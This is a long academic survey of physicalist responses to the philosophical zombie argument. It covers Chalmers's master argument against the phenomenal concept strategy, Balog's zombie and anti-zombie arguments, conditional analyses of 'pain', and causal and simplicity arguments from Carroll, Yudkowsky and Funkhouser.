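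The transparency thesis would also cause trouble for some dualists. Frankish notes that if it is true, our concepts of experiences cannot refer to the same things as any theoretical concept that refers directly, even a non-physical one. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain experience in terms of something more basic. Cortesi's assumptions create a similar problem for one of the views that Chalmers takes most seriously, on which protophenomenal properties make up experiences without being experiences themselves. If experiences are nothing over and above those properties, and the essence of an experience is just how it feels, it is hard to see how the properties could fail to be experiential.

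## How physicalists can answer: deny the conceiving or deny the inference

Cortesi argues that physicalists who think zombies are inconceivable must either explain away the impression that pain reveals its own nature, or say that experiences depend on physical things but are distinct from them. Physicalists who think zombies are conceivable must instead explain how something coherent can be impossible.

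### Is a zombie a contradiction?

Analytic functionalists such as David Lewis hold that words for experiences are defined by the typical causes and effects of those experiences. On this view, to be in pain is to be in an inner state that injuries typically cause and that typically makes people cry out and pull away. P settles what states a person has and what those states do, so a perfect reasoner could deduce from P that a supposed zombie with a burnt hand is in pain. The description of a zombie would then contradict itself.

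Jackson eventually joined this camp. Balog recounts in *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem* that Jackson first gave what he called the "There must be a reply" reply to arguments like his own. He thought that causal closure would force a dualist to say that experiences have no physical effects. He found this harder to believe than the denial of any premise except the premise that experiences exist. He concluded that one of the other premises had to be false, although he could not say what was wrong with it.

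Balog is a physicalist, but she thinks functionalists are wrong about our concepts. When she judges that she is in pain, she applies the concept directly to the experience, without thinking about her behaviour or what her inner states tend to cause. Pain itself could still be a functional state, but nobody could find this out by analysing the concept. Functionalists also have to explain why so many people who understand the word "pain" see no contradiction in the idea of a zombie.

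Ludwig Wittgenstein's private language argument offers another way to find a contradiction. On one reading, people can apply the word "pain" to themselves only if the word is also linked to public behaviour that lets others judge when to apply it. This link might rule out a creature that behaves exactly as we do but feels nothing. Balog does not assess the argument, because she wants a defence of physicalism that does not depend on a disputed theory of meaning.

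Kirk tries to show that the idea of zombies is incoherent without defining experience by its function. He argues that if zombies are conceivable, it should also be conceivable that each of us is a zombie with added experiences that have no effects. The body would do all the processing involved in noticing, comparing and remembering. The experiences would contribute nothing to it, so Kirk thinks we could not notice them or think about them. But we do both, so he concludes that this supposition is incoherent, and that the idea of zombies is too.

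A dualist can deny that thinking about an experience requires the experience to cause the thought. Chalmers says that a proper account of our judgments about experience removes the problem. On his account, an experience can be part of the thought about it. Balog objects that "acquaintance", Chalmers's word for our relation to our experiences, just labels the mystery. Even so, Kirk's argument depends on the premise that only causation can put us in touch with our experiences, and this premise is less obvious than the fact that we are in touch with them.

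Type-C physicalists expect the contradiction to be found later. Chalmers replies that only a functional analysis could connect experience with structure and change. If he is right, the contradiction will be found only if functionalists are right about experience. He argues by elimination, so his reply depends on his having considered every plausible alternative, but type-C physicalists have not named one he missed.

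### Why we might conceive of something impossible

Many type-B physicalists explain the gap between P and Q by the way we think about experience. They say our phenomenal concepts are so unlike our physical concepts that no reasoning could connect them, even if both refer to the same brain states. Stoljar named this approach the phenomenal concept strategy. If it works, we would find zombies conceivable whether or not physicalism were true, so finding them conceivable is not evidence against physicalism.

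Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin propose a psychological version. We use one mental faculty to think about physical processes and another to think about experiences. Because these faculties work independently, a sensation and its matching brain state would seem only contingently connected even if they were identical.

Chalmers replies that psychologists could also explain how we conceive of red squares, since we think about colour and shape in different ways, and how we conceive of five-horned animals and silicon-based life. Nobody would infer that any of these are impossible. Kripke explained both why it seems that heat could have been something other than moving molecules and how it can seem so even though it is impossible. Chalmers thinks Hill and McLaughlin give only the first kind of explanation for zombies, showing why zombies are conceivable but not how they could be both conceivable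 and impossible.

Hill and McLaughlin can answer that they do not mean to prove zombies impossible. They think there are other reasons to believe that sensations are brain states, and they only want to explain why the identity seems contingent. This is a fair answer, but it means the case for the identity rests mostly on those other reasons.

Brian Loar tries to supply the missing half by explaining how two such different concepts could refer to the same property. He claims that phenomenal concepts are recognitional, like the concept someone forms on seeing an unfamiliar cactus and thinking "that sort again". A person can recognise the cactus without knowing any botany, so the recognitional concept and the botanist's concept can refer to the same plant even though no reasoning connects them. Loar also claims that a phenomenal concept picks out its property through that property itself, rather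 than through some effect it has. In Chalmers's terms, the concept has a single intension.

Chalmers thinks these claims conflict. The concept of the cactus can share its referent with the botanist's concept because it picks out the plant by the visual experience the plant causes. Some other plant could have caused that experience, so the concept has two intensions. If phenomenal concepts each have a single intension, as Loar claims, the same explanation can't show how they could refer to physical properties. Chalmers says that in every other known case, two concepts that each have a single intension and aren't connected by reasoning refer to different things. Loar could add that phenomenal concepts simply do refer to physical properties, but he would then be assuming a strong necessity in order to explain one.

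Polcyn, in *Does the Conceivability of Zombies Entail Their Possibility?*, sides with Loar. He sees no good reason why a phenomenal concept and a microphysical concept could not share a primary intension while remaining distinct. If they did share one, zombies would not even be 1-possible. This shifts the burden of proof back to Chalmers, whose rule about other pairs of concepts rests on cases that do not involve experience. Physicalists who use the phenomenal concept strategy think experience is the exception to that rule.

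### An experience inside the concept

*In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) gives an account of what makes phenomenal concepts exceptional. It does not matter what a thought about water is made of, provided that something in the brain has the right causal connection with water. But when someone attends to a present pain and thinks "this hurts", the thought refers to pain because it contains that pain, much as a paint card can show a colour by having a patch of it. Thoughts about past pains or other people's pains do not contain the pains they are about, but Balog says that they depend on thoughts that do.

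She uses this account to explain why zombies are conceivable. A phenomenal concept does not refer by way of a description, so a reasoner has no description to match with P. She also uses it to explain why facts about the brain do not seem to explain why a certain state feels giddy. A person who feels giddy already has a vivid grasp of what giddiness is like, and this grasp does not come from information about causes.

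Balog says that once we know how H2O behaves, it no longer makes sense to suppose that water is some non-physical stuff that merely accompanies H2O. She considers Block and Stalnaker's "ghost water", which would exist alongside H2O and do everything that H2O does. Even if it existed, "water" would refer to both ghost water and H2O, so we could not conclude that water was ghost water and not H2O. But it makes perfect sense to suppose that experiences merely accompany brain states.

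Balog agrees in one sense with Cortesi's claim that we grasp the essence of an experience by feeling it. On her account, the property we are thinking about is present in the thought, and what it feels like is essential to it. But if that property is physical, the thought does not present it as physical. She reports Block's view that acquaintance does not reveal the essence of an experience under every description. A type-B physicalist can therefore accept much of what makes Cortesi's thesis attractive and still deny that feeling pain shows us everything about its nature.

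Levine objects that something can be physically present in a thought without being present to the thinker. A thought contains many chemical processes that we are not aware of. Balog has to reply that experiences differ from most things in the brain because there is something it is like to have them. That is true on anyone's view, but it relies on the fact that physicalists find hard to explain. The account is also neutral between physicalism and dualism, since Chalmers holds a version of it and thinks that the experience inside the concept is non-physical.

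### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers has a general argument, known as the master argument, against every version of the strategy. Let C be the claim that we have phenomenal concepts with whatever special feature the physicalist proposes. In Balog's example, the feature is that they contain the experiences they refer to. Our "epistemic situation" covers which of our beliefs about experience are true, whether they are justified, and whether they give us substantial knowledge, as Mary's new belief about red does. The argument runs:

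1. Either it is conceivable that P is true and C is false, or it is not.
2. If it is conceivable, then physics cannot explain C.
3. If it is not conceivable, then C cannot explain our epistemic situation.
4. So either physics cannot explain C, or C cannot explain our epistemic situation.
5. The strategy needs both explanations, so it fails.

Step 2 relies on a demanding idea of explanation. If physics explained C in this sense, P would make clear why C had to be true, and nobody could coherently suppose that P was true and C false. Chalmers does not assume here that whatever is conceivable is possible.

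Step 3 relies on the idea that if P implies C, zombies have the special concepts too. But according to Chalmers, zombies are not in our epistemic situation, because a zombie who says "I am conscious" is wrong. So having the special concepts would not be enough to put someone in that situation.

Balog answers that the argument treats C as one claim when we can state it in two ways. We can describe our phenomenal concepts in terms of how experiences feel, or we can describe the same concepts in terms of neurons or particles. She then accepts both of the conclusions that Chalmers expects to hurt her:

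| | C in phenomenal terms | C in physical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Is it conceivable that P is true and C is false? | Yes | No |
| Can physics explain C? | No | Yes |
| Can C explain our epistemic situation? | Yes | No |

Neither version of C can both be explained physically and explain why we find a gap between P and consciousness. But Balog says that if physicalism is true, the two versions state the same fact, and a fact can be explicable under one description and not under another. The master argument shows a second gap in our understanding, between P and our phenomenal concepts. Chalmers could infer a gap in the world from this only by assuming the principle that the strategy was meant to challenge.

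Chalmers objects that this is circular, because Balog treats the second gap as she treated the first, by denying that it shows anything about the world. She replies that her account also explains why creatures with our concepts would face both gaps even in a purely physical world. She calls this "the next best thing" to explaining Q in terms of P.

Balog's reply shows that physicalism is consistent with the gaps. But only the phenomenal version of C explains our situation, and nobody can see how physics makes that version true. Her reply therefore doesn't explain, starting from physics, why zombies seem possible. She thinks that neither side can refute the other without assuming what it has to prove.

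Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet reject step 3 instead. They argue that zombies are in the same epistemic situation as us, provided that we describe the situation without assuming that we have something they lack. A zombie Mary who left her room would also gain a new concept and new true beliefs, but her beliefs would be about a different state. A physicalist can then describe C in neutral terms that apply to both zombies and us, and say that C explains the situation we share with them. Balog rejects this reply because she thinks neutral descriptions leave out the substantial knowledge that comes from feeling the experience, and Chalmers rejects it because he denies that the zombie's belief is true.

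Yetter-Chappell attacks type-B physicalism in a different way in *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*. She describes a thinker who has complete physical knowledge and phenomenal concepts, and whose brain lets her work out immediately which physical states are which experiences. Yetter-Chappell argues that this thinker would know these connections a priori. If so, type-B physicalists are wrong to say that even a perfect reasoner could not deduce Q from P.

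A type-B physicalist can doubt whether this thinker is reasoning at all. Someone could be born with a tendency to believe that water is H2O. The belief would be true and the tendency reliable, but that would not make chemistry a priori. So Yetter-Chappell needs her thinker to understand the connection between a brain state and an experience, not merely to have a brain that produces the right answer. Type-A and type-B physicalists disagree about whether there is such a connection to understand.

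### Zombies who argue for dualism

Balog's 1999 paper, *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, makes a more aggressive argument that uses zombies to refute the principle that is supposed to make them possible. Balog targets the thesis that if physicalism is true, every truth follows a priori from P. CP for negative conceivability amounts to this thesis when terms have a single intension.

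Suppose that the zombie argument is sound. There is then a purely physical world with a zombie version of Frank Jackson in it, who lectures in zombie Oxford and gives the same argument for dualism, word for word. Balog writes "pain+" for the zombie's word "pain". She reasons as follows:

1. The thesis about a priori truths is necessary if it is true at all, so it is true in the zombie's world.
2. "Pain+" refers to a brain state that the zombie is sometimes in, so he speaks truly when he says "I am in pain+".
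3. "Pain+" has the same connections with the zombie's other concepts as "pain" has with ours. We cannot deduce from P that someone is in pain, so he cannot deduce from P that someone is in pain+.
4. All the premises of the zombie's argument are therefore true, and physicalism is false in his world.
5. But his world is purely physical, so physicalism is true in it.

The zombie's argument is valid but its conclusion is false, so one of its premises must be false, and the matching premise of the original argument must be false too. Balog thinks the false premise is the thesis about a priori truths.

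Chalmers rejects step 2. The zombie argument tacitly assumes that someone is conscious, which is true when we make the argument but false when a zombie does, so the zombie's argument fails. If zombies debated whether anyone is conscious, he says, those who denied it would be right.

Balog thinks this makes zombies absurdly deluded. When a zombie takes an aspirin, his friend can explain why by mentioning his headache+, and the explanation seems correct. Whenever the zombie says he is in pain+, he is in a brain state that reliably goes with the word, and on most theories of meaning the word would refer to that state. Shoemaker goes further and argues that since we are physically just like zombies, our words for experiences must refer to physical states too. A dualist who thinks we refer to experiences by being acquainted with them will not accept Shoemaker's conclusion, but could still allow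 that a zombie, who is acquainted with nothing, refers to whatever state causes his words.

Other critics might say that a zombie has no thoughts at all, because thought requires consciousness. Balog answers with partial zombies, who have pleasures and conscious thoughts but no pains, and then with a case without zombies. In that case, yogis can directly detect a certain state of their brains, which they call "flurg". Detecting it does not feel like anything, and they do not know that it is a brain state. The yogis cannot deduce from a complete description of their world that a flurg has occurred, so they could use the thesis about a priori truths to argue that flurgs are not physical. But a flurg is a brain state by stipulation, so their argument must be wrong.

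Chalmers could treat "flurg" the way he treats Yablo's example of "oval". Yablo suggests that "oval" might pick out a shape only through the response it produces in us, so that nobody could know a priori which mathematical curves are ovals. Chalmers replies that if the word works like this, we know a priori that ovals are whatever shapes produce the response. Similarly, P specifies which brain state makes the yogis say "flurg", so a perfect reasoner who had their concept could work out when flurgs occur. Balog would object that the concept refers to the state directly, without any description of the state's effects. But it is hard to see what makes the concept refer to that state other than the fact that the state triggers it, and P includes that fact.

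Balog also notes that the yogis, unlike us, would not be tempted by dualism, because they do not seem to have any insight into what a flurg is. We do seem to have insight into what pain is, and she thinks this impression misleads us into expecting that we could tell if pain were a brain state.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, Balog grants that her 1999 argument does not work against the positive-conceivability version of CP. Her argument depends on what zombies cannot rule out a priori, which is a matter of negative conceivability. Zombies reason as we do, so they can deduce no more about pain+ than we can about pain. But it does not follow that a zombie could coherently imagine a duplicate of himself without pain+, because if pain+ is a brain state, there is no such situation to imagine.

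### Purely physical minds

Balog's later defence begins by rewriting the zombie argument. We know from experience, not a priori, that someone is conscious. Balog moves this fact from the premises into the conclusion, which leaves only premises that the argument's defenders take to be a priori. The conclusion becomes "if anyone is conscious, physicalism is false", which is equivalent to "if physicalism is true, nobody is conscious". Anyone who accepts the zombie argument is therefore claiming to know a priori that there are no purely physical minds (Balog's name for anti-zombies). To resist the argument, she only needs to show that we cannot rule them out.

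She thinks the feature of our concepts that makes zombies conceivable also makes purely physical minds conceivable. No physical description is by definition enough for pain, so we can suppose without contradiction either that a brain state occurs without pain or that pain is a brain state. We might even conceive of rocks or stars that are conscious because of their physical properties. Perhaps our concepts rule this out by requiring a conscious being to have at least simple cognition. Even then, we can identify experiences with physical states of creatures that have it.

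Balog recognises that this is not enough, because a dualist can still use CP and the conceivability of zombies to rule out purely physical minds. To reverse this argument, as Frankish does, she would need purely physical minds to be positively conceivable, and she is not sure that our conception of them is clear enough. So she returns to the phenomenal concept strategy to explain why CP fails. She is willing to grant that CP holds for water, mountains and everything else except experiences, which she exempts because phenomenal concepts refer in a special way.

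This defence is more modest than the 1999 argument, and easier to defend, because it does not require showing that CP contradicts itself. Its weakness is that it depends on the phenomenal concept strategy. If Chalmers is right that the strategy does not explain how zombies could be both conceivable and impossible, the exception for experiences looks like something physicalists have added to save their view.

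### If the meaning of "pain" depends on which view is true

David Braddon-Mitchell, John Hawthorne and Robert Stalnaker independently proposed an answer that begins with the words for experience. Majeed, in *A Priori Conditionals and the Conceivability of Zombies*, presents their idea as two conditional claims, both of which they think we can know a priori:

- If our world contains non-physical states of the kind dualists believe in, then "pain" and similar words refer to those states.
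- If our world contains no such states, then these words refer to whatever physical states play the right causal roles.

Suppose that the non-physical states, which Majeed calls "spooky states", accompany the brain activity of everyone who has burnt a hand, except Anna. If this is our world, "pain" refers to spooky states and Anna is not in pain. Nobody can rule this out a priori, so it is conceivable that P is true and Anna is not in pain. Now suppose instead that our world is purely physical. "Pain" then refers to physical states, which Anna has in every world where P is true, setting blockers aside. We would have to describe the first situation as one in which Anna is in pain and the others have spooky states as well.

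Majeed concludes that conceivability does not guarantee possibility when a concept has this conditional structure. In Chalmers's terms, however, CP still holds. The situation we conceived of corresponds to a possible world, and "P is true and Anna is not in pain" is true in that world if we take it as actual. The statement is therefore 1-possible, but we cannot infer from this that it is 2-possible.

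Chalmers can add T and fall back on his argument that a purely physical zombie world would lack something our world has, even if "pain" has two intensions. But if the second conditional is a priori, it is not conceivable that P and T are true and nobody is in pain. If we take a purely physical world as actual, "pain" refers to the physical states that play the role, and the people there have them. Braddon-Mitchell accepts this and says that we mistake conceiving that zombies are *possible* for conceiving of zombies. We can conceive that they are possible because we can conceive that dualism is true, in which case they would be.

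Chalmers replies that the description of a zombie seems just as coherent once we distinguish the two ideas. Torin Alter adds that this sort of confusion normally goes away when someone points it out. For example, people who think they can imagine Hesperus without Phosphorus change their minds when they realise they were imagining a different object in the morning sky. Majeed answers that people can be wrong about exactly what they find conceivable, since these impressions are not very precise. That is possible, but it is no reason to think they are wrong in this case.

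The main evidence for the second conditional is a thought experiment in which a completely reliable oracle tells us that there are no spooky states. We would conclude that pain is physical, rather than that nobody had ever been in pain. Chalmers and Alter agree that we would react this way, but explain it by our certainty that we feel pain. That certainty comes from experience, so our reaction does not show what follows a priori from P and T.

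Majeed replies that what a word's primary intension picks out, given a hypothesis about our world, must be knowable a priori. Majeed says everyone agrees that if there are no spooky states, experiences are physical. This conditional must therefore be either a priori or false. But a dualist such as Chalmers can reject it by saying that in a purely physical world taken as actual, "pain" picks out nothing. On this view, someone who believed the oracle would have two beliefs that a perfect reasoner could not combine, and the thought experiment shows which one people would keep. Majeed also points out that philosophers can know a priori only what their own concepts are, and would need surveys to find out whether other people's concepts have the conditional structure.

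If the conditional proposal is right, it blocks the anti-zombie argument too. It implies that purely physical people with our brains would be conscious if their world were actual, so anti-zombies are conceivable and 1-possible. But if our world contains spooky states, "pain" refers to those states in every possible world, and purely physical people do not have them. Anti-zombies would then be 1-possible but not 2-possible, and dualism could still be true. So we could not use the conceivability of zombies or anti-zombies to find out which kind of world we live in.

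### Zombie worlds out of reach

Piccinini accepts that zombies are possible but denies that this refutes physicalism. He thinks physicalists need to deny only that zombie worlds are accessible from ours, meaning possible from the standpoint of our world.

This is consistent with S5. *Access Granted to Zombies*, a reply to Piccinini, explains that the rules of S5 hold even if worlds fall into separate groups, with each world accessible from all the worlds in its own group and from none outside it. Our world could belong to one group and the zombie worlds to another. According to Piccinini, whether they share a group with us depends on whether physicalism is true, so a dualist who assumes that they do is begging the question. He supports this with a pro-physicalist parody of the zombie argument.

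His proposal is consistent, but it does not give physicalists a new reply. The zombie argument concerns what could have been the case, given how things are. If no zombie world is accessible from ours, then zombies are not possible in that sense, even if there are zombie worlds elsewhere. CP would then fail for the kind of possibility that matters to the argument. A physicalist who says this holds a type-B view, and Chalmers can ask, as he usually does of such views, what makes the zombie worlds inaccessible, apart from the wish to save physicalism.

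### Which answers need anti-zombies

The anti-zombie argument is more useful to type-C physicalists than to functionalists, who do not need it because they think they have already found the contradiction in a zombie. Type-C physicalists have not found one, but if they accept CP and find anti-zombies coherent, they have a reason to expect one. But type-C dualists can likewise use zombies to predict a contradiction in anti-zombies.

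Balog's 1999 argument does not mention anti-zombies, and would count against CP even if they were incoherent. Her later defence needs them to be coherent, but does not infer that they are possible. Type-B physicalists in general cannot use the anti-zombie argument to establish physicalism, since they reject CP. They can still use it against a dualist who accepts CP, to show that the principle can be used to argue for physicalism as well as dualism. They do not need the anti-zombie argument if the phenomenal concept strategy explains why CP fails for experiences. Otherwise, the conflict between the zombie and anti-zombie arguments is one of the few reasons they can give for doubting CP without already assuming physicalism.

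## Whether science or overall theory could decide instead

Brown expects brain research, not a priori reasoning, to show whether zombies or anti-zombies are ideally conceivable. Cortesi describes two outcomes that someone with this view might wait for. Scientists might explain experience in physical terms and leave nothing puzzling, or they might have to accept that no physical account can fully explain it.

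### Findings that could count

Chemists can explain why water is liquid without leaving a puzzle. Anyone who knows how water molecules attract and slide past one another can work out that water will pour. A comparable explanation of pain would let anyone with the concept of pain use facts about neurons to work out who was in pain. Zombies would then stop seeming coherent. It would not be enough for people to stop feeling puzzled, since they might just have got used to the question. If no such explanation were ever found, that would not establish dualism, because type-B physicalists do not expect one either.

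Evidence for dualism could come from a physical event in the brain that had no sufficient physical cause. Suppose physicists could track everything acting on a neuron and found that it sometimes fired when the physical forces were too weak to make it fire, and that this happened only when the person was in pain. Interactionist dualists predict something like this. Balog agrees that such evidence could turn up, but says that none has and that the prospects are poor. Physicists might also explain the extra firing by positing a new physical force, so it would support dualism only if it depended on the pain in a way that no physical condition could account for.

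In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, the physicist Sean Carroll thinks we already know the laws of physics that apply in everyday life, including inside our brains. He calls these laws the Core Theory. They could be wrong, but he wants anyone who claims that consciousness alters them to write down the new equations and explain what happens to the conservation of energy.

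Some theories that link consciousness with unusual physics make predictions. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, who think consciousness works through quantum events, predicted that neurons would protect large-scale quantum states from disturbance. In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, dismisses the idea as hopeless but supports funding the experiments. A positive result would be a surprising discovery about neurons, but a physicalist could accept it.

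### A perfect correlation between a brain state and pain

Balog argues that no data could separate a physicalist from a dualist who accepts causal closure. Suppose neuroscientists study a brain state, B, in thousands of volunteers and find that it always accompanies pain. The physicalist thinks pain is B, while the dualist thinks pain is a further property that a law of nature produces whenever B occurs and at no other time.

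| Experiment | Physicalist's prediction | Dualist's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scan people who have burnt a hand and report pain | B is present, because their pain is B | B is present, because only B produces pain |
| Stimulate the brain to produce B | Pain, because B is pain | Pain, because of the law |
| Suppress B with a drug | No pain | No pain |
| Trace the causes of a cry of "ouch" | A complete chain of physical causes | The same chain |

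These results are equally probable on both views, so they should not change anyone's relative confidence in the two views. Someone who was 60 per cent confident in physicalism and 40 per cent confident in this kind of dualism should remain so, however many volunteers take part.

The correlation would count against looser kinds of dualism. A dualist with no view about the laws might give a perfect correlation only a 0.5 chance, while the physicalist is certain of it. If we began with equal confidence in each, observing the correlation should raise our confidence in physicalism to about 67 per cent. But it would not count against a dualist who predicted the strict law from the start.

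The theories of consciousness that Brown wants to test face the same difficulty. Suppose experiments showed that a mental state is conscious exactly when the person represents being in it, as higher-order theories imply. A physicalist could conclude that being conscious consists in being represented this way, while a dualist could conclude that a law connects experience with states of this kind.

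Brown still has an answer, because Balog agrees with Chalmers that no physical description implies an experience a priori. Type-C physicalists expect future knowledge to prove this wrong. If they are right, scientists could discover facts from which a perfect reasoner could deduce who is in pain, and no contingent law would be needed to connect those facts with the pain. Balog's argument therefore shows that correlations cannot decide between physicalism and dualism, but it does not rule out the kind of explanation Brown is waiting for.

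### The causal argument

When two theories fit the same data, people can still ask which is better overall. Balog says that the main argument for physicalism is about causation, and she attributes versions of it to David Papineau and Barry Loewer, both from 1995. We can set it out with the example of a hand on a hot stove:

1. Pain causes people to pull their hands away.
2. By causal closure, the movement has a sufficient physical cause.
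3. The movement does not have two separate causes that are each sufficient.
4. So the pain is not something separate from the physical cause.

A dualist has to reject one of the first three steps, and each choice has a cost:

- **Epiphenomenalism:** Pain has no physical effects, so it never makes anyone move a hand. This rejects step 1.
- **Denying causal closure:** Some movements have no sufficient physical cause, although physicists have found no such case. This rejects step 2.
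- **Overdetermination:** The pain and the brain state are each enough to move the hand. This rejects step 3.

Balog finds epiphenomenalism too implausible to take seriously and thinks dualists do best to accept overdetermination, which she calls unintuitive but acceptable. On this view, when someone touches a hot stove, the pain and the brain state both cause the hand to move. The two causes don't occur together by chance, because a law makes the pain accompany the brain state. It is still odd that the brain state would have moved the hand even without the pain.

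Chalmers denies that the zombie argument commits him to epiphenomenalism. He thinks it leaves three options, which he ranks roughly in this order: Russellian monism, epiphenomenalism and interactionism. Russellian monism gives experiences a role in physical causation by making them part of the intrinsic nature of matter. He also takes seriously a form of interactionism based on quantum mechanics. On some interpretations, a quantum system with several possible outcomes "collapses" into one of them, and consciousness might underlie the collapse. He does not favour this view, but he knows of no decisive argument against it.

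According to Balog, Papineau has since argued that Russellian monism explains mental causation no better than dualism does. Its defenders also have to explain how the experiences of particles could combine into a person's experience, which seems at least as hard as explaining how a brain could produce it.

The causal argument depends partly on physics, because experiments could refute causal closure, and it does not depend on what anyone can conceive. It is a good reason to prefer physicalism but not a proof, since a dualist can accept one of the unwelcome consequences without contradiction.

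### Simplicity in the world and in what is possible

Physicalists also say their view is simpler. Hill and McLaughlin (1999), in *There Are Fewer Things in Reality Than Are Dreamt of in Chalmers's Philosophy*, complain that Chalmers needs a "swarming mass" of basic laws to connect brains with experiences. Chalmers replies that there might be very few, perhaps only a single principle that takes a description of any complex physical system and yields a description of its experience. An interactionist might need two, one from the physical to experience and one from experience to the physical.

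A dualist theory with one law is much better than one with many, but it still has one more law than the physicalist needs, as well as an extra kind of basic property. Chalmers can repeat that a type-B physicalist needs basic principles too, such as "pain is B". These make the physicalist's theory longer, but if they are true, they add nothing to the world, because pain and B are the same thing.

Chalmers claims a different kind of simplicity for CP, which avoids the second space of possible worlds that he calls "modal dualism". The views therefore economise in different places:

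| | Basic properties | Extra laws for experience | Spaces of possible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dualist who accepts CP | Physical and experiential | At least one | One |
| Type-B physicalist | Physical | None | Two |
| Type-A or type-C physicalist who accepts CP | Physical | None | One |

By these measures, the physicalists in the last row have the simplest view. But they have to claim that a perfect reasoner could deduce experiences from physics, which Chalmers and Balog both deny. Simplicity gives physicalists a reason to keep looking for such a deduction, but it cannot show that one exists.

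The choice between the other two views is harder, because there is no obvious way to weigh having fewer laws of nature against having fewer spaces of possible worlds. In an earlier draft, *Illuminati, zombies and metaphysical gridlock*, Balog used simplicity and explanatory power to support a physicalist reply to the zombie argument, though even there she thought that neither side could win. In her later paper, she suggests that the advantages of the two views may be impossible to compare. One reason to give more weight to the physicalist's advantage is that preferring fewer basic laws has often served scientists well, while preferring fewer kinds of possibility has no similar record. However, that record comes from explaining how things behave, and dualists doubt that experience is a matter of behaviour.

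This comparison also affects the zombie argument. Balog points out that CP is unlike "2 + 2 = 4", which we can know without comparing theories of the world. If the case for CP is that it belongs to the simplest overall account, we have to count the extra laws and properties it requires if zombies are conceivable. The zombie argument then cannot be much more certain than the comparison of theories it was meant to make unnecessary.

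### What zombies would say about consciousness

A zombie would complain of toothache, describe sunsets and insist that it was conscious. Yudkowsky thinks this makes the zombie argument absurd. His reasoning, in *Zombies! Zombies?*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A zombie twin of Chalmers would write the same books about consciousness, for the same physical reasons.
2. These reasons do not include consciousness, because there is none in the zombie's world.
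3. The same physical reasons are enough to explain why Chalmers writes his books.
4. So if Chalmers is right about being conscious, the physical process that makes him write about it has reached the truth by luck.

Chalmers accepted the first three steps in *The Conscious Mind*, where he called the situation "at once delightful and disturbing". Yudkowsky thinks the situation is a reason to reject the theory, which requires consciousness, a separate physical cause of our talk about consciousness, and a fortunate match between the two. Physicalists and interactionists can both give the simpler explanation that we talk about consciousness because we are conscious.

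Chalmers replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had refuted, at most, the claim that consciousness has no effects. The zombie argument requires only that zombies are possible, which an interactionist or a Russellian monist can also accept. Yudkowsky answered that the two claims are either both true or both false. If consciousness helps to make neurons fire, a world without it lacks some of the causes of that firing, and its zombies would write about consciousness for no reason.

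Chalmers has the stronger argument here, because his answer to Perry works in this case too. An interactionist can conceive of zombies whose behaviour has gaps in its causes, and still hold that our own experiences have effects. But dualists who accept causal closure can't give this reply. They can say that experiences are a second cause of what we say about them, but they have to admit that we would have said the same things without the experiences.

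Chappell defended these dualists in the same discussion. He said that the match between experience and talk is no miracle, because a law of nature guarantees it, and that Yudkowsky had found something bizarre in the zombie world but no contradiction. He is right that there is no contradiction, but if the laws are contingent, they could have given us pleasure whenever our brains made us complain of pain. Dualists have to accept as a basic fact that the laws match our experiences to what we say. Physicalists who identify pain with B do not need this fact, because on their view the state that makes us complain is the pain.

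Carroll directs a similar argument at panpsychists, who think consciousness is present throughout nature, and at anyone else who wants to explain consciousness without changing physics. He compares two worlds that obey the Core Theory. P-world is purely physical, while Ψ-world is physically the same but fundamentally made of consciousness. When someone in Ψ-world says "I have conscious experience", the words have the same physical causes as in P-world. So Carroll concludes that our introspective reports give us no reason to think we live in Ψ-world.

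A panpsychist can object that consciousness still matters in Ψ-world, since everything there consists of it. Carroll replies by comparing two identical coffee cups, one on a wooden table and one on an iron table. The iron table holds up its cup, but the wooden table does so equally well, so being made of iron doesn't explain why the cup stays up.

Chalmers makes an argument that applies to both Yudkowsky and Carroll. He argues that a belief about a present pain is more than a tendency to say certain words, because the pain is part of the belief and helps to justify it. A zombie may reason without mistakes, but it lacks this evidence. If he is right, we have evidence of our own experiences that does not consist of anything we say.

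This answers the worry that we might be zombies for all we know, but it does not give us a reason to prefer Ψ-world to P-world. Someone who feels pain can rule out P-world only by assuming that nobody there feels pain, but Carroll, as a physicalist, thinks that purely physical people can be conscious.

### Funkhouser's call for modesty

In *A Call for Modesty*, Funkhouser (2012) argues that philosophers expect too much from a priori reasoning about the mind. He thinks it can help us work out what follows from a view but should not settle whether experience is physical. He criticises both the zombie argument and Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument. Kim's argument, a relative of the causal argument, is that a sufficient physical cause leaves nothing for a separate mental cause to do.

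Funkhouser suggests, against Kim, that mental and physical causes can have different effects. If you want a Japanese maple in one part of the garden, your desire explains why a tree is roughly there, and the exact state of your brain explains why it is at that precise spot. He adds that he would not mind if some effects had two causes.

He argues, against Chalmers, that we can have empirical grounds for thinking that physical states necessitate experience before we know how they do so. People could reasonably believe that the chemistry of water makes it liquid long before anyone could explain how. If we have such grounds, we can reverse the zombie argument, starting from the premise that zombies are impossible and concluding that either they are not ideally conceivable or CP has an exception.

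Funkhouser thinks that this exception would not be arbitrary. We explain away the apparent possibility of water that is not H2O by saying that we have misdescribed what we imagined. If whatever feels like pain is pain, we cannot explain away the apparent possibility of zombies this way. So if physical states necessitate pain, we should expect experience to be the case where conceivability does not imply possibility.

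The empirical grounds are hard to find. Observed correlations do not provide them, because the correlations fit a law of nature just as well as a necessary connection. Funkhouser appeals partly to simplicity and partly to science's success in explaining other things that once seemed mysterious. In an online discussion of the paper, Mark Sprevak objected that past successes support a prediction about consciousness only if consciousness is relevantly similar to the earlier cases. Dualists deny that it is, because we know about experience through introspection and it does not seem to be a matter of structure and change. The argument may therefore persuade only people already inclined towards physicalism.

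Funkhouser replied that gravity and life also once seemed unique, which is a fair warning against trusting a sense of mystery. But scientists explained gravity and life largely by explaining how things behave, and Chalmers has argued that such an explanation would leave out experience. Funkhouser would have to answer that argument to show that the earlier successes are a good guide, and answering it would take the kind of a priori work he hoped to rely on less.

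### Balog's proposal that both views are true

Balog thinks dualists and physicalists are deadlocked. Dualists use CP to rule out purely physical minds, while physicalists use the conceivability of such minds to argue against CP, and she sees no neutral principle that could decide between them.

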